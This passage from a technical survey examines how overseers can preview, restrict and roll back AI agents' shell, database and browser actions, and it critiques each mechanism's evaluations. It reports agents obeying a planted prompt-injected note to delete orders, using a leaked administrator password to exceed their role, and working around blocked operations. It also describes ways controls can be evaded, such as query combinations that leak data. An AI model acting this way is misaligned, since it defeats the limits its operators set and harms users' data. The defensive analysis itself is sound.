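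DeltaBox saves the files by freezing the layer with the latest changes and putting an empty layer on top for new ones. It saves the memory by making a frozen duplicate of the running agent process, which shares its memory with the original until one of them changes something. To roll back, DeltaBox switches to the old file layers and starts a new process from the duplicate. It saves both the files and the memory between actions, while the agent is waiting for the model to choose the next one, so they always belong to the same moment.

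The method is fast because little changes between steps. In the researchers' measurements, an average step changed 12.2% of the memory and about 0.005% of the files. Saving a state took 10.83 milliseconds but added no delay, because it happened while waiting for the model. Restoring one took 1.86 milliseconds on average. Two existing sandboxes that save a whole virtual machine took 0.4 to 1.1 seconds for each operation.

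Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for training agents and for letting them explore several solutions to a problem, both of which require constant backtracking. It therefore has no step in which a person or an approver examines a command's effects. It also saves only files in the task's folder, so a rollback would not undo a mistaken change elsewhere in the virtual machine. DeltaBox shows that undo can be fast enough to use after every command, but overseers would need another way to decide when to use it.

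To save memory, DeltaBox can skip the full snapshot after commands that its rules classify as read-only. If the rules misclassify a command that changed a file, DeltaBox still keeps the change in a file layer. The same mistake in a permission filter could let a destructive command run with no way to undo it.

### A sandbox built on transactions

A transaction, an idea from databases, is a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, applied it to an agent's shell commands. A filter first sorts commands into three groups. Commands on a safe list run immediately, and the sandbox blocks those on a destructive list. For any other command, the sandbox copies the project before running it, then restores the copy if the command ends with an error or keeps the changes if it succeeds.

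Yan reports that the sandbox blocked 100% of the destructive commands and reversed 100% of the failed ones. Both figures come from Yan's own test set of 10 scenarios, with 20 attempts in each category. The destructive commands were already on the sandbox's list, so the first result shows that the list works as written but doesn't show that it is complete. Even if the attempts were independent, 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

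The rule for undoing changes is a more serious weakness because it relies on errors to detect harm, and destructive commands often succeed. If a script deleted the wrong folder and finished normally, the sandbox would accept the change and discard the only copy of the lost files. The design is useful against failures such as half-finished installations. But the incidents users most often report involve an agent overwriting or deleting the wrong thing, and the design would help with those only if the command failed or was on the list.

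Copying the project also takes time. In Yan's test on a 250-megabyte project, installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it. That is an increase of 39%, although Yan reports the overhead as 14.5%. A larger project would take longer to copy.

### Secrets, messages and remote systems

All these systems can reverse changes to local files, but many harmful effects happen elsewhere. If a command sends a password to another computer, restoring the files does not bring it back. Wu and colleagues found this when they tested the YoloFS approach on SABER, where 21.2% of tasks ended in harm, slightly more than the 19.7% with no approval step. They attribute this to credentials that had already been sent out by the time the agent saw a summary. Their version lacked the permission requests that YoloFS uses to prevent such reads, so the result supports using those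 requests more than it discredits YoloFS as a whole.

Caper prevents such losses by disconnecting the network while a command runs. Its report still shows any attempted connection, which program made the attempt and what that program had read beforehand. But many ordinary commands need the network, and a command that fails without it gives an incomplete preview. Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a substitute server that records each request and returns a placeholder. Another option is to allow access to approved sites, such as package registries, because Caper can discard whatever the command downloads, though it cannot take back uploads.

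Remote systems need their own form of undo. Dong and colleagues list three:

- a service can support transactions
- the sandbox can hold outgoing messages until someone approves them
- the agent's software can take a compensating action, which is a second action that offsets the first

In Yan's example, an agent starts a rented server and then fails a later check. Restoring the local files would leave the server running, so the software has to send the provider a shutdown request. Each type of action needs a remedy like this, and some have none. An agent can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the recipient may already have acted on the first message. Providers can more easily make deletion reversible. Railway did this after the PocketOS incident by adding a 48-hour delay, which applies whatever software the customer's agent uses.

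Achalla and Kumar (2025), in *NaSh*, accept this limit in their design for a shell that takes instructions in ordinary language. The shell runs a command, inspects the result and reverts it if necessary, but this cycle covers only the local computer. They leave calls to outside services for future work.

### Long lists of changes

Staging lets users decide after a command has run instead of before, when they can see what it changed, but there may be too many changes to review. The kernel test ended with more than 100,000 files to commit, and no one could check each of them. Users who approve nearly every permission prompt may well accept a long list of changes too, although neither Zhong and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested how people review such lists.

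A shorter report is easier to review, but leaving out the wrong details can hide harm. Caper reduces a typical record from 62.5 kilobytes to 0.9, and for small text files its report includes the lines that changed. When Wu and colleagues removed those lines and left only the names and sizes of the files, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. The whole increase came from overwritten files, which looked like ordinary edits, while deleted files were obvious from the list alone. A review screen that lists only filenames would therefore be weakest against overwriting, which was the most common harm in Zhong and colleagues' incident reports.

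For databases and other files that people cannot read directly, even a measure as rough as file size may help. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a database update, and the project's `make` command also dropped three tables. The approver blocked the command because the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update script. File size would not have revealed the problem if the command had replaced the data with the same amount of other data.

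### The check-to-use gap

A preview describes the system at one moment, and the system can change before the real action runs. For instance, an agent might confirm that a meeting room is free and then try to book it a few seconds after a colleague does. An attacker can exploit this check-to-use gap by replacing a file after the agent has checked it.

The size of the gap depends on the type of preview. A dry run always has a gap because the program runs once for the preview and again for real. If a person takes ten minutes to approve the preview, that adds ten minutes. A prediction also has a gap, because the command it describes has yet to run. Caper avoids the second run by keeping the result that the approver examined. Staging does the same for the agent's own changes, but the user or another agent may edit the original files in the meantime. YoloFS gives each agent a separate view of the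 files, and Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions to other software.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, created a benchmark to measure how often agents leave such gaps between tool calls. It has 66 tasks that involve banking, workplace messages, travel and office work, each with at least two tool calls. The researchers judged that 56 of the tasks could have a gap, because an early call reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged. They tested three defences with GPT-4o as the agent:

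- **Rewriting the request.** A model rephrased the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of plans with a gap fell only from 55 to 53, perhaps because the requests were too specific to leave the agent much choice.
- **Monitoring the calls.** Software watched for risky pairs of tools and stopped the agent when it found one. It detected 25% of the gaps in the benchmark's reference solutions but only 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
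- **Combining tools.** The researchers merged risky pairs into single tools that check and act together. In the messaging tasks, the average gap shrank from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defences, the share of completed runs that contained a gap fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks in a benchmark of 66. These figures count opportunities for something to go wrong, not actual failures or attacks. The shorter gaps may matter more, since they leave less time for something to change, but combining tools requires someone to know in advance which calls belong together. That is practical for booking a room or sending a message, but much harder for a shell, where any two commands may depend on the same file.

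Only two of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey are mainly about this problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies cases where a page changes within a single browser step, after the agent has chosen what to click but before the click arrives.

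## Database tools: what parsing, permissions and transactions guarantee

An overseer can learn more from a statement in SQL, the language of most relational databases, than from a shell command. SQL has a defined grammar, so a parser can reliably tell a `DELETE` from a `SELECT`, which reads data, and find the table and the condition that chooses the rows. The database engine also parses the statement, and can refuse an operation on a particular table or row based on which account sent it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that SQL queries therefore need less sandboxing than code in a general-purpose language such as Python.

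These advantages have limits. A statement can call functions stored in the database, and those functions may contain any kind of code. The number of rows a condition matches also depends on the data, which the statement doesn't show.

### Three ways to restrict a database tool

The simplest control is a filter on statement types. AgentNLQ, a system from the bank JPMorganChase, turns questions in ordinary language into SQL. *AgentNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the application blocks nine types of statement: insert, update, delete, merge, create, alter, drop, truncate and replace. This list covers the usual ways to change data, but it omits statements that change permissions and does not limit reading. The paper does not explain how the application recognizes each type. If it searched for the word "delete", it would block a harmless query about a column named `delete_requested`,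 whereas a parser would recognize that the query only reads data.

*DRL* (2026), a design for software that sits between a model and a company database, accepts only statements that begin with `SELECT` or `WITH`. Like an allow list for shell commands, this rule also blocks types of statement that nobody anticipated. But a `SELECT` can still change data by calling a function that does so.

With a read-only connection, the database itself enforces the restriction. *SQL Query Engine* (Ijaz, 2026) describes software in which the driver (the library that connects a program to the database) sets each connection to read-only, and PostgreSQL then rejects any attempt to change or drop a stored table. The connection can still read everything its account can read. Ijaz's example configuration logs in as `postgres`, the conventional name of the account with unlimited powers. Because the read-only setting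 applies to the connection and not to the account, the same login could delete data through another program.

A restricted role limits what the agent's account can do. An administrator might let the agent's role read `orders` and update `customers` but delete from neither, and some databases can restrict a role to certain rows. The engine checks these permissions for every statement, whichever program sends it. Unlike the code freeze at Replit, a missing permission stops a deletion even if the model attempts it.

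| Control | Who enforces it | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Statement filter | The application | All reading, and any change its rules do not recognize |
| Read-only connection | The database, for that connection | All reading that the account allows, including costly queries |
| Restricted role | The database, for that account | Every granted operation, on any number of the rows it covers |

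A read-only mode can also be just a filter. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) reports that the read-only check in its MySQL connector for agents could fail to block some statements, and warns that the database account's permissions are the real boundary.

An agent's database permissions need to match those of the user making the request. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many agents connect through one shared account that can read far more than most users are allowed to. The database then cannot identify which user made the request. Showing the model only a few tables does not solve this because, as *DRL* warns, the connection can still reach data the model has not been told about.

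### One DELETE with three conditions

Suppose a `customers` table has 8,000 rows, 12 of which are test accounts with email addresses ending in `@test.example`. A user asks an agent to delete the test accounts. In the conditions below, `%` stands for any text.

| Statement | Rows deleted | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| `DELETE FROM customers WHERE email LIKE '%@test.example'` | 12 | The test accounts |
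| `DELETE FROM customers WHERE email LIKE '%test%'` | 57 | The test accounts and 45 real customers, such as one whose address contains "contest" |
| `DELETE FROM customers` | 8,000 | Everyone |

AgentNLQ's filter and a read-only connection would each block all three statements, including the one the user wanted. A role with permission to delete from the table would allow all three. *Soteria* (2026), a system that checks agents' plans against formal rules, includes a more selective rule that any query containing "DELETE" must also contain "WHERE". This blocks the statement that deletes everyone but allows the one that deletes 57 people, and no rule about the text can detect that 57 is too many.

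A rule about the data can sometimes block a mistaken write. Agents often write code for a single task and then discard it, while the database persists. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) therefore argues that rules about valid data belong in the database, the last point at which software can reliably stop a bad write. In this example, the database might refuse to delete any customer who has placed an order. The test accounts have no orders, so the correct statement succeeds. If any of the 45 real customers has an order, the broader statement fails and deletes nobody. If none of them has an order, the rule offers no protection.

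### How much a restricted role prevents

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, compared a restricted role with a text filter. The role could read, add, change and delete rows, but not drop tables or alter their structure. The filter searched for patterns found in destructive statements. Scripts, rather than an AI model, ran a fixed set of mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB.

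| Mistake | Damaging cases | Prevented by the role | Prevented by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables or other objects | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 100% | 67% |
| Mass deletion of rows | 12 | 25% | 50% |
| Mass update of rows | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Cleaning up live data instead of test data | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The role's results follow almost directly from its permissions. The filter's results are probably too favourable, because the researchers wrote the filter and the mistakes in the same week. For example, the filter blocks updates that have no condition, and all the mass updates they wrote lacked one. Neither control stopped a reasonable cleanup statement from running against the live data, because it contained nothing forbidden.

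Kaya and colleagues also gave database tasks to live agents built on small open-weight models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters in the main tests. On PostgreSQL, agents with full access permanently lost protected data in 13.7% of trials, and agents with the restricted role did so in 5.1%. Most of the improvement occurred because restricted agents could not drop a backup copy of the orders table. Agents lost original rows in 4.9% of trials with either level of access. About half of those losses occurred when the agent followed an instruction planted in a customer support note and deleted orders, which the restricted role allowed.

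Agents also found substitutes for blocked operations. In 6 of 36 trials of a task to free disk space on PostgreSQL, the restricted agent was blocked from emptying or dropping a table and deleted rows from it instead. The restricted role was much more effective on Valkey, a database that stores values under keys. Most losses on Valkey came from commands that erase a whole database, and withholding those commands reduced the share of trials that lost original data from 11.1% to zero.

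A role restricts an agent only if the agent has no login with more privileges. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the tables. The password appeared in the restricted agents' results in 106 of 4,032 trials, and the agents used it in 24 of those, mostly to change a table's structure in a way that the user had requested but the role did not allow. Larger commercial models may behave differently.

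Restricting a role also gets harder as the task gets broader. An agent repairing a database's structure, as in the July 2026 loss, needs permission to alter tables, so this role would have prevented the repair as well as the accident.

### Previewing a change in a transaction

When a role has to allow deletions, a transaction can show how many rows a statement deletes before the deletion becomes permanent. With the overly broad condition from the customer example, the preview works as follows:

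1. `BEGIN` opens a transaction.
2. The `DELETE` runs, and the database reports that it deleted 57 rows. Other connections still see all 8,000 customers.
3. A person or a program compares 57 with the 12 test accounts they expected.
4. `ROLLBACK` restores the 57 rows. If the count had been 12, `COMMIT` would have made the deletion permanent.

The count is exact because the engine has run the statement on the real data. It can still mislead, since a wrong condition might match 12 real customers. PostgreSQL can also return the deleted rows, so a reviewer can check the names. The count leaves out rows deleted from other tables. If the database is set to delete a customer's orders along with the customer, removing 12 customers could remove hundreds of orders and still report 12.

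Not every statement can be undone this way. Kaya and colleagues found that rolling back a `DELETE` restored the rows in PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite, but rolling back a dropped table worked only in PostgreSQL and SQLite. MySQL and MariaDB commit the open transaction before they drop a table, so the "preview" actually deletes the table and makes any earlier changes in the transaction permanent. PostgreSQL also has exceptions, such as `DROP DATABASE`, which cannot be run inside a transaction.

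Even a successful rollback in PostgreSQL does not undo everything:

- **Sequence values.** A sequence generates numbers such as customer IDs, and it does not go back after a rollback. If a deletion adds an entry to a numbered log, the rollback removes the entry, but the next one skips a number. This matters only if other software expects no gaps.
- **Locks.** Until the transaction ends, other programs can read the affected rows but have to wait before changing them. If a reviewer takes ten minutes to decide, part of a live application may stall for ten minutes.
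- **Outside effects.** A database can run a function automatically whenever a row changes. If that function sends a message to another system, the rollback cannot recall it.

Rolling back at once releases the locks while the reviewer decides, but running the statement again after approval creates a check-to-use gap, because the data can change in the meantime. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* describes a related problem in SQL that models wrote to enforce rules about data. Under PostgreSQL's default settings, code that checks a condition and then acts on it can conflict with another transaction doing the same. PostgreSQL's general remedy is to use its strictest isolation level, which makes transactions behave as if they ran one after another, and to retry when they conflict. The generated SQL used it in only one of 60 trials.

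A program could avoid both problems by running the approved statement in a new transaction, comparing the deleted rows with the list the reviewer saw, and committing only if they match. The locks would then last a moment instead of ten minutes. But the function that sends messages would run twice, so this method suits only tables whose automatic functions someone has checked.

### Why a read-only query can do harm

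A query that changes no rows can still disclose data or use up the database's capacity. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a query paired every row of one table with every row of another. Each table had 13.8 million rows, which makes about 190 trillion pairs, and the agent stopped responding for 30 minutes. Ijaz's software returns at most 50 rows by default, but limiting the rows returned may not reduce the work needed to produce them.

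A time limit on each query is a more direct protection. *DRL* instead checks the database's plan for each query before running it, and rejects any plan that would read certain busy tables in full. This can block a legitimate yearly report that needs to read a whole table.

Query results can also redirect the agent. In Kaya and colleagues' main test, agents that read the planted support note followed it in 35% to 48% of cases on the four SQL databases. A read-only connection would have prevented the deletion the note asked for, but the agent could still have acted through another tool, such as email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest keeping query results from the model. The model would write the query and the analysis code in advance, and ordinary software would run them. The agent then could not change its query after seeing the data, and that ability is much of the reason for using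 an agent in data analysis.

### Permitted queries that together disclose protected data

Suppose a company lets analysts see totals and averages but no individual salaries. Each query may follow that rule, but several answers together may narrow down what one person earns. Access controls usually don't detect this because they check each query separately. An agent makes the problem worse by quickly planning and combining queries, sometimes ones the user had not thought of.

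Wang and colleagues measured this in a wider security study of six data-analysis agents, four open-source and two commercial. They defined 14 attack techniques and prepared 25 test cases for each, based on the tables of real benchmark databases. BigQuery's agent could run only 11 of the techniques. They ran 3,075 tests in total, including additional runs that tried three other models in one agent.

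Two of the techniques combine permitted queries to reveal protected data. In one, the user chooses the queries, and in the other the user states a goal and the agent plans them.

| System | User chooses the queries | Agent plans the queries |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-source agents | 8% to 44% | 20% to 40% |
| BigQuery | 12% | 12% |
| Databricks | 0% | 4% |

Each percentage is the share of test cases that succeeded, meaning that they produced any unauthorized effect, even one confined to a single response. With 25 cases per technique, Databricks' 4% is one case and BigQuery's 12% is three, so the study shows that this kind of leak is possible in commercial products but gives only a rough idea of how often it happens. The lowest open-source results are also hard to interpret, because one of the agents often failed to connect to the database.

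The choice of model strongly affected the success rate. In DB-GPT, one of the open-source agents, replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with any of three other models reduced the rate from 40% to between 4% and 8% when the agent planned the queries. When the user chose the queries, the rate fell less, from 44% to between 16% and 32%. A more careful model may decline to pursue a suspicious goal, but the goal is harder to recognize when each request looks like ordinary analysis.

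### Rules for how data may be combined

Data-flow control adds rules about how a query may combine data that the user is allowed to read. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) proposes that databases enforce such rules themselves, as they already enforce access permissions. In one example, the database removes any result based on fewer than three people when a member of the public runs the query. In another, it lets a user's status change from "created" to "verified" and leaves the row unchanged if an update attempts anything else.

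To apply a minimum group size, the database needs to know which rows contributed to each result. Researchers write this as a formula in which × means that the query joined two rows and + means that it merged several contributions into one result. If a query joins a department *d* to its two employees, *e₁* and *e₂*, and averages their salaries, the result comes from

*d* × *e₁* + *d* × *e₂*.

A database may compute the same average faster, in a way that corresponds to the formula *d* × (*e₁* + *e₂*). A rule that counted symbols would give different answers for the two formulas, so the researchers always expand the formula before applying a rule. Only two employees contributed here, so the rule removes the department's average.

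Recording these formulas for every query would be slow. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) describes software that instead rewrites the query to count the contributing employees while computing the average and drop any department with fewer than three. This added approximately 0% to the running time across five database engines. The rules can also apply to data that an agent adds. In one example, an agent preparing a tax return may enter a meal as a business expense only up to half its cost, and the database rejects any larger amount.

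The method has two main drawbacks. Someone has to foresee which combinations are harmful and write the rules, and the current version does not cover some kinds of query, such as those that use negation or recursion.

It also does not yet solve the problem that Wang and colleagues measured. Each query in a series could draw on three or more people, but the answers together could still reveal one person's salary. Summers and colleagues leave rules that span several queries to future research. *Environment Steering* (2026), a later paper, says that the method was designed for single queries and does not natively represent an agent's multi-step work. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking how much an agent has disclosed over a whole session. They note that the agents also lacked older protections such as query budgets, which limit how many questions a user may ask, and differential privacy, which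 adds random noise to the answers. A tight budget would also stop honest analysts, who often ask many related questions, and noise makes the answers less accurate for everyone.

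## Browser tools: judging a click by its consequences

A browser call may contain only a screen position, so an overseer has to look elsewhere to find out what the call will do. By contrast, a SQL statement includes its operation and table, and a shell command includes at least the name of a program.

### What a browser call contains

*Atomicity for Agents*, a study of ten open-source browser agents, describes three ways for an agent to act on a web page. The agent can imitate a person using a mouse and keyboard, clicking at screen coordinates. It can select an element, such as a button, by its identifier in the page's structure. Or it can send the browser a script to run, which is as hard to judge from its text as a shell script.

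Agents also differ in how they observe a page. Some work from screenshots. Others read the document object model (DOM), the tree of elements from which the browser draws the page, or a simplified version of it that screen readers also use. Some combine the two approaches.

Click coordinates have no fixed meaning. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng et al., 2025), a paper on sandboxing browser agents, points out that a rule allowing clicks at one position and forbidding others would make no sense, because what occupies that position depends on the site, its current state and the screen's resolution. Typed text is easier to interpret, but its effect also depends on the page. For example, pressing Enter starts a new line in one field and submits the form in another.

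### One checkout page

Suppose a user asks an agent to order a particular kettle from an online shop if the total is $50 or less. The agent reaches the checkout page, which shows a total of $46, and proposes a click at (640, 512). On the previous page, a click there opened a list of delivery options. An overseer could examine four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the overseer learns | What may remain unknown |
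|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Where the click will land | What is there |
| Screenshot | A "Place order" button, a total of $46 and a delivery address | Anything off screen, such as a ticked box for a monthly subscription |
| Page structure | The button's label and the form it belongs to, including fields that are off screen | What the page's scripts will do after the click |
| Outgoing web request | The browser is about to ask the shop to place an order | The total, if the request doesn't include it |

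A browser communicates with a website by sending requests in a protocol called HTTP. Each request has a method, an address and sometimes a body with further data. By convention, GET requests only retrieve data and POST requests usually submit it, but a site's developers can break this convention. On Amazon, Meng and colleagues recognize an order by a POST request to an address ending in `place-order`. This works whether the agent clicked the button, pressed Enter or ran a script.

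Amazon shows the total on the checkout page but does not include it in the order request, so software that enforces a spending limit needs both the page and the request. The $50 limit appears only in the user's instructions. The request doesn't exist until the agent clicks. Software can hold the request back at that point, but a person who must approve the click beforehand can't see it.

### Confirmation before consequential steps

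One way to control a browser agent is to have it stop and ask the user before a consequential step. OpenAI trains its models to do this and gives them a written policy listing the kinds of action that need confirmation, such as purchases and certain messages. Developers who build on the models can supply their own policy. The model applies the policy itself, so it will not ask if it fails to recognize that a click is consequential, for example if it mistakes "Place order" for a link to another review page.

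OpenAI has measured how often its agents ask before acting when they should. In May 2025, it reported a rate of 94% for its browser agent Operator, up from 92% for the version released in January. *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published two months later, gave 92.1% and 90.8% for the same two versions, and 91.0% for their successor, ChatGPT agent. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little. OpenAI also believed that the 91.0% understated the agent's true rate, because the test had wrongly counted many correct responses as failures. In the test, ChatGPT agent asked before every financial transaction and every change to permissions, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

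The three GPT-5.6 models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they scored 0.98 to 1.00 on financial transactions, 0.98 to 0.99 on high-stakes messages, and 0.93 to 0.94 on other actions that need confirmation. GPT-5.2 had scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.94.

A score of 0.93 may be less reassuring over a long task. If misses were independent, an agent that took ten such steps would ask before all of them only 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48). The 2025 measure also counts only failures to ask, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% but be nearly useless.

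OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures outcomes instead. The company placed its models in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management applications, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused resources that made mistakes likely. Every task could still be completed safely. These are the results published at launch for two of the models, without and with the confirmation policy:

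| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without | GPT-5.6 Sol, with | GPT-6 Astra, without | GPT-6 Astra, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Overall rate | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths. It had less effect on Astra, which already made few of them, and did not reduce Astra's data leaks. Sol's 7.4% is compatible with its score of 0.98 for confirming financial transactions because the figures come from different tests, and the workplace tasks were meant to mislead. This suggests that a high confirmation score on one set of tasks is weak evidence of how a model will perform on harder ones. Since OpenAI designed the tasks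 to be difficult, the rates in the table probably overstate how often these failures happen in ordinary use.

### Restricting the sites an agent can use

A harness can also restrict which websites an agent can visit. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT agent from some sites associated with illegal or harmful activity. On sensitive sites, such as email and banking, a feature called Watch Mode paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. This kept the user present, but they still had to notice a bad click in time.

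Google's Agent Origin Sets give an agent read-only access to some sites and permission to make changes on others. Meng and colleagues consider two levels of access too coarse. In the kettle example, read-only access to the shop would prevent the purchase, while full access would allow it but also let the agent change the saved address or order something else.

Meng and colleagues tested whether a language model could choose the sites from the user's request alone. When a request named one site, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it in all 205 tasks, and GPT-5.1 did so in 191. When a request named no site, the models correctly selected none in 96% to 99% of tasks. Most of the mistakes on these requests came from guessing. For example, when asked to post a question about a Sony television, models often selected Sony's website, although the user could have meant any shop that sells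 the television.

A restriction on which sites an agent can visit has to cover every route to them. In an early experiment, Meng and colleagues found that when they blocked only the agent's command for opening an address, the agent could still reach a forbidden site through ordinary browsing.

### Predicting the impact of a click

A model could instead examine the screen and the proposed action, predict the consequences, and have the harness ask the user only when those consequences seem serious. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024) studied this for mobile apps. The researchers held workshops with experts to develop a taxonomy of the effects of interface actions, collected examples of actions with such effects, and tested how well language models classified them. Giving the models the taxonomy improved their reasoning, but they remained unreliable on the subtler or more complex categories.

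Those models are now more than two years old, and current ones may do better. But better reasoning can't supply facts missing from the screen. Whether the kettle order is reversible depends on the shop's cancellation rules, which the checkout page may not show. A cautious predictor would have to treat the order as irreversible and ask for confirmation, even if the shop allows free cancellation for an hour.

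Checking the result after a click avoids some of this guesswork. *Atomicity for Agents* suggests having a model compare the new page with the intended result and plan again if they don't match. This could stop one wrong click from leading to several more. But it requires an extra model call for every step, the judging model can be wrong, and a payment will have gone through before the check happens.

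### Pages that change before the click arrives

All the checks so far depend on the page staying the same until the agent acts. Browser agents may take 5 to 15 seconds to choose a step, and web pages often change in that time as advertisements load and prices update, so there is a check-to-use gap within a single call.

*Atomicity for Agents* defines the problem in terms of an action's target, meaning the element or value that the action refers to. Let *B*(*a*, *s*) be the target of action *a* when the page is in state *s*. If the page is in state *s*<sub>c</sub> when the agent looks at it and in state *s*<sub>u</sub> when the action arrives, the action goes wrong when

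*B*(*a*, *s*<sub>c</sub>) ≠ *B*(*a*, *s*<sub>u</sub>).

The researchers tested ten agents on 14 cases. Nine of the cases used pages the researchers had built, which changed at set times, and the other five used real websites. Each case had a clear test of success.

| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link the agent meant to click | 7 of 10 |
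| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 after an agent with a $600 limit decides to buy | 10 of 10 |
| Validity | A one-time login code expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that resisted layout changes select elements instead of coordinates. If the intended button moves, the call still finds it, and if the button disappears, the call usually fails without activating something else. Reading the page's structure isn't enough, since another agent, Midscene, reads it but clicks by position, and it failed every layout case.

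Selecting the right element doesn't help when the price changes, because "Buy" is still the correct button. The researchers therefore added a check just before each action. While the model is deciding, two standard browser features record changes to the page's elements and text, and to the size of visible elements. If they record a relevant change before the agent acts, the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

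They tested this in one agent framework, running each of the 14 cases ten times. Without the check, every case produced failures, and adding a warning to the model's instructions that pages can change made no measurable difference. With the check, there were no failures, and each step took less than 0.05 seconds longer. About 0.13 seconds still passed between the check and the action, compared with around 10 seconds of planning before.

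The result is less surprising given that every test page changed at a bad moment and the check stops the agent after any relevant change. On real sites, a refreshed advertisement could also stop the agent, and the failure rate doesn't include these needless stops. The check also covers only the page in the browser, so it would miss a price increase that the shop makes on its server without updating the page.

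Closing the remaining gap would require changing browsers themselves. *Atomicity for Agents* proposes letting an agent attach a condition to an action, so that the browser performs the action only if the condition still holds. In the kettle example, the browser would press "Place order" only if the page still showed $46.

### Controlling requests instead of clicks

Meng and colleagues' system, ceLLMate, lets the agent click freely and controls the web requests that result:

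1. The website's developers, or a trusted third party, write an "agent sitemap" that gives each security-relevant request a name, such as `ViewCart`, `UpdateCart` or `PlaceOrder`.
2. They or another trusted party write policies that allow, forbid or set conditions on these named actions.
3. When the user describes a task, a language model chooses the sites and the smallest set of policies that the task needs. It also fills in values such as a $50 limit. The model reads only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so instructions planted on a web page cannot influence its choice.
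4. The user reviews the chosen policies, changes them if necessary and approves them.
5. A browser extension intercepts every HTTP request the agent's browser makes and allows or blocks it according to those policies.

When the agent clicks "Place order" for the kettle, the extension recognizes the request as `PlaceOrder` and compares the total with $50. The checkout page has gone by then, so the extension uses the last total it saw there. That total is $46, so the order goes through. If the total had risen to $61 while the agent was deciding, and the page had displayed the new total, the extension would block the order.

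The agent's own actions can also make the total out of date, for example if it changes the quantity and checks out before the page has recalculated the price. ceLLMate partly addresses this by slowing down rapid actions so that the page has time to update. A price limit also needs a limit on the number of orders, or an agent with a $50 limit could place two orders for $49 each.

This approach also handles many layout changes. If a pop-up moves to where the agent is clicking and the click would start a subscription, the subscription request needs its own permission, which an order for a kettle would not normally include.

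### How well ceLLMate worked

Meng and colleagues first tested whether models could choose the right policies. They prepared 209 tasks on shopping, travel and software-development sites, and two researchers labelled the smallest set of policies for each. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 chose exactly that set in 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of site.

The models did worse when they also had to fill in values. On 32 shopping tasks, they got both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of cases. They often left out a value that the user had only implied. In other cases, they granted a permission the task didn't need or confused similar things, such as a wish list and a shopping cart. The user can correct these mistakes before approving the policies, which takes one review at the start instead of a question at every step. But a user who approves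 the list without reading it gives the agent any excess permissions for the whole session.

The researchers tested the blocking itself on two tasks from a security benchmark for browser agents. Each task involved responding to an issue, a problem report on the software-development site GitLab, and the chosen policies let the agent read and write issues. The researchers then simulated an agent completely under an attacker's control by replacing the agent with 12 scripts. Each script attempted a different attack goal from the benchmark, such as deleting a project or giving an outsider access, and ceLLMate blocked all 12.

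The perfect score follows largely from the case study's design, since every goal required an action that the policies forbade. The score does show that the extension enforces its rules whatever the agent does, which a confirmation policy inside the model cannot guarantee. The study did not measure how many legitimate tasks an agent could still complete under these policies.

ceLLMate added a small delay, much shorter than the time an agent spends waiting for its model. A series of 11 navigation steps on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without ceLLMate, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.02 seconds with one of 300.

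### What request-level control needs to know

The sitemap is both the main strength of this approach and its main drawback. It lets an overseer write a rule about placing orders without knowing where the button is or how the agent will press it. But the approach depends on having a sitemap, because otherwise the extension has only methods and addresses, and can't reliably tell an order from a change of delivery date.

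Meng and colleagues wrote their GitLab sitemap by hand. It covered 51 operations on projects, while GitLab documents roughly 190 programming interfaces. They compare the work to writing documentation and expect that software could do part of it for sites built with common frameworks. Someone would still have to update the sitemap whenever the site's requests change. If an entry is missing or wrong, ceLLMate adds no protection for that action, and the user may not know. A company could reasonably maintain sitemaps for a few internal web applications, but an agent that browses the whole web would mostly visit sites that have none.

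Some traffic is also hard to interpret. Many sites use WebSockets to keep a connection open for live updates, and they often send data over it in their own formats. ceLLMate does not control these messages.

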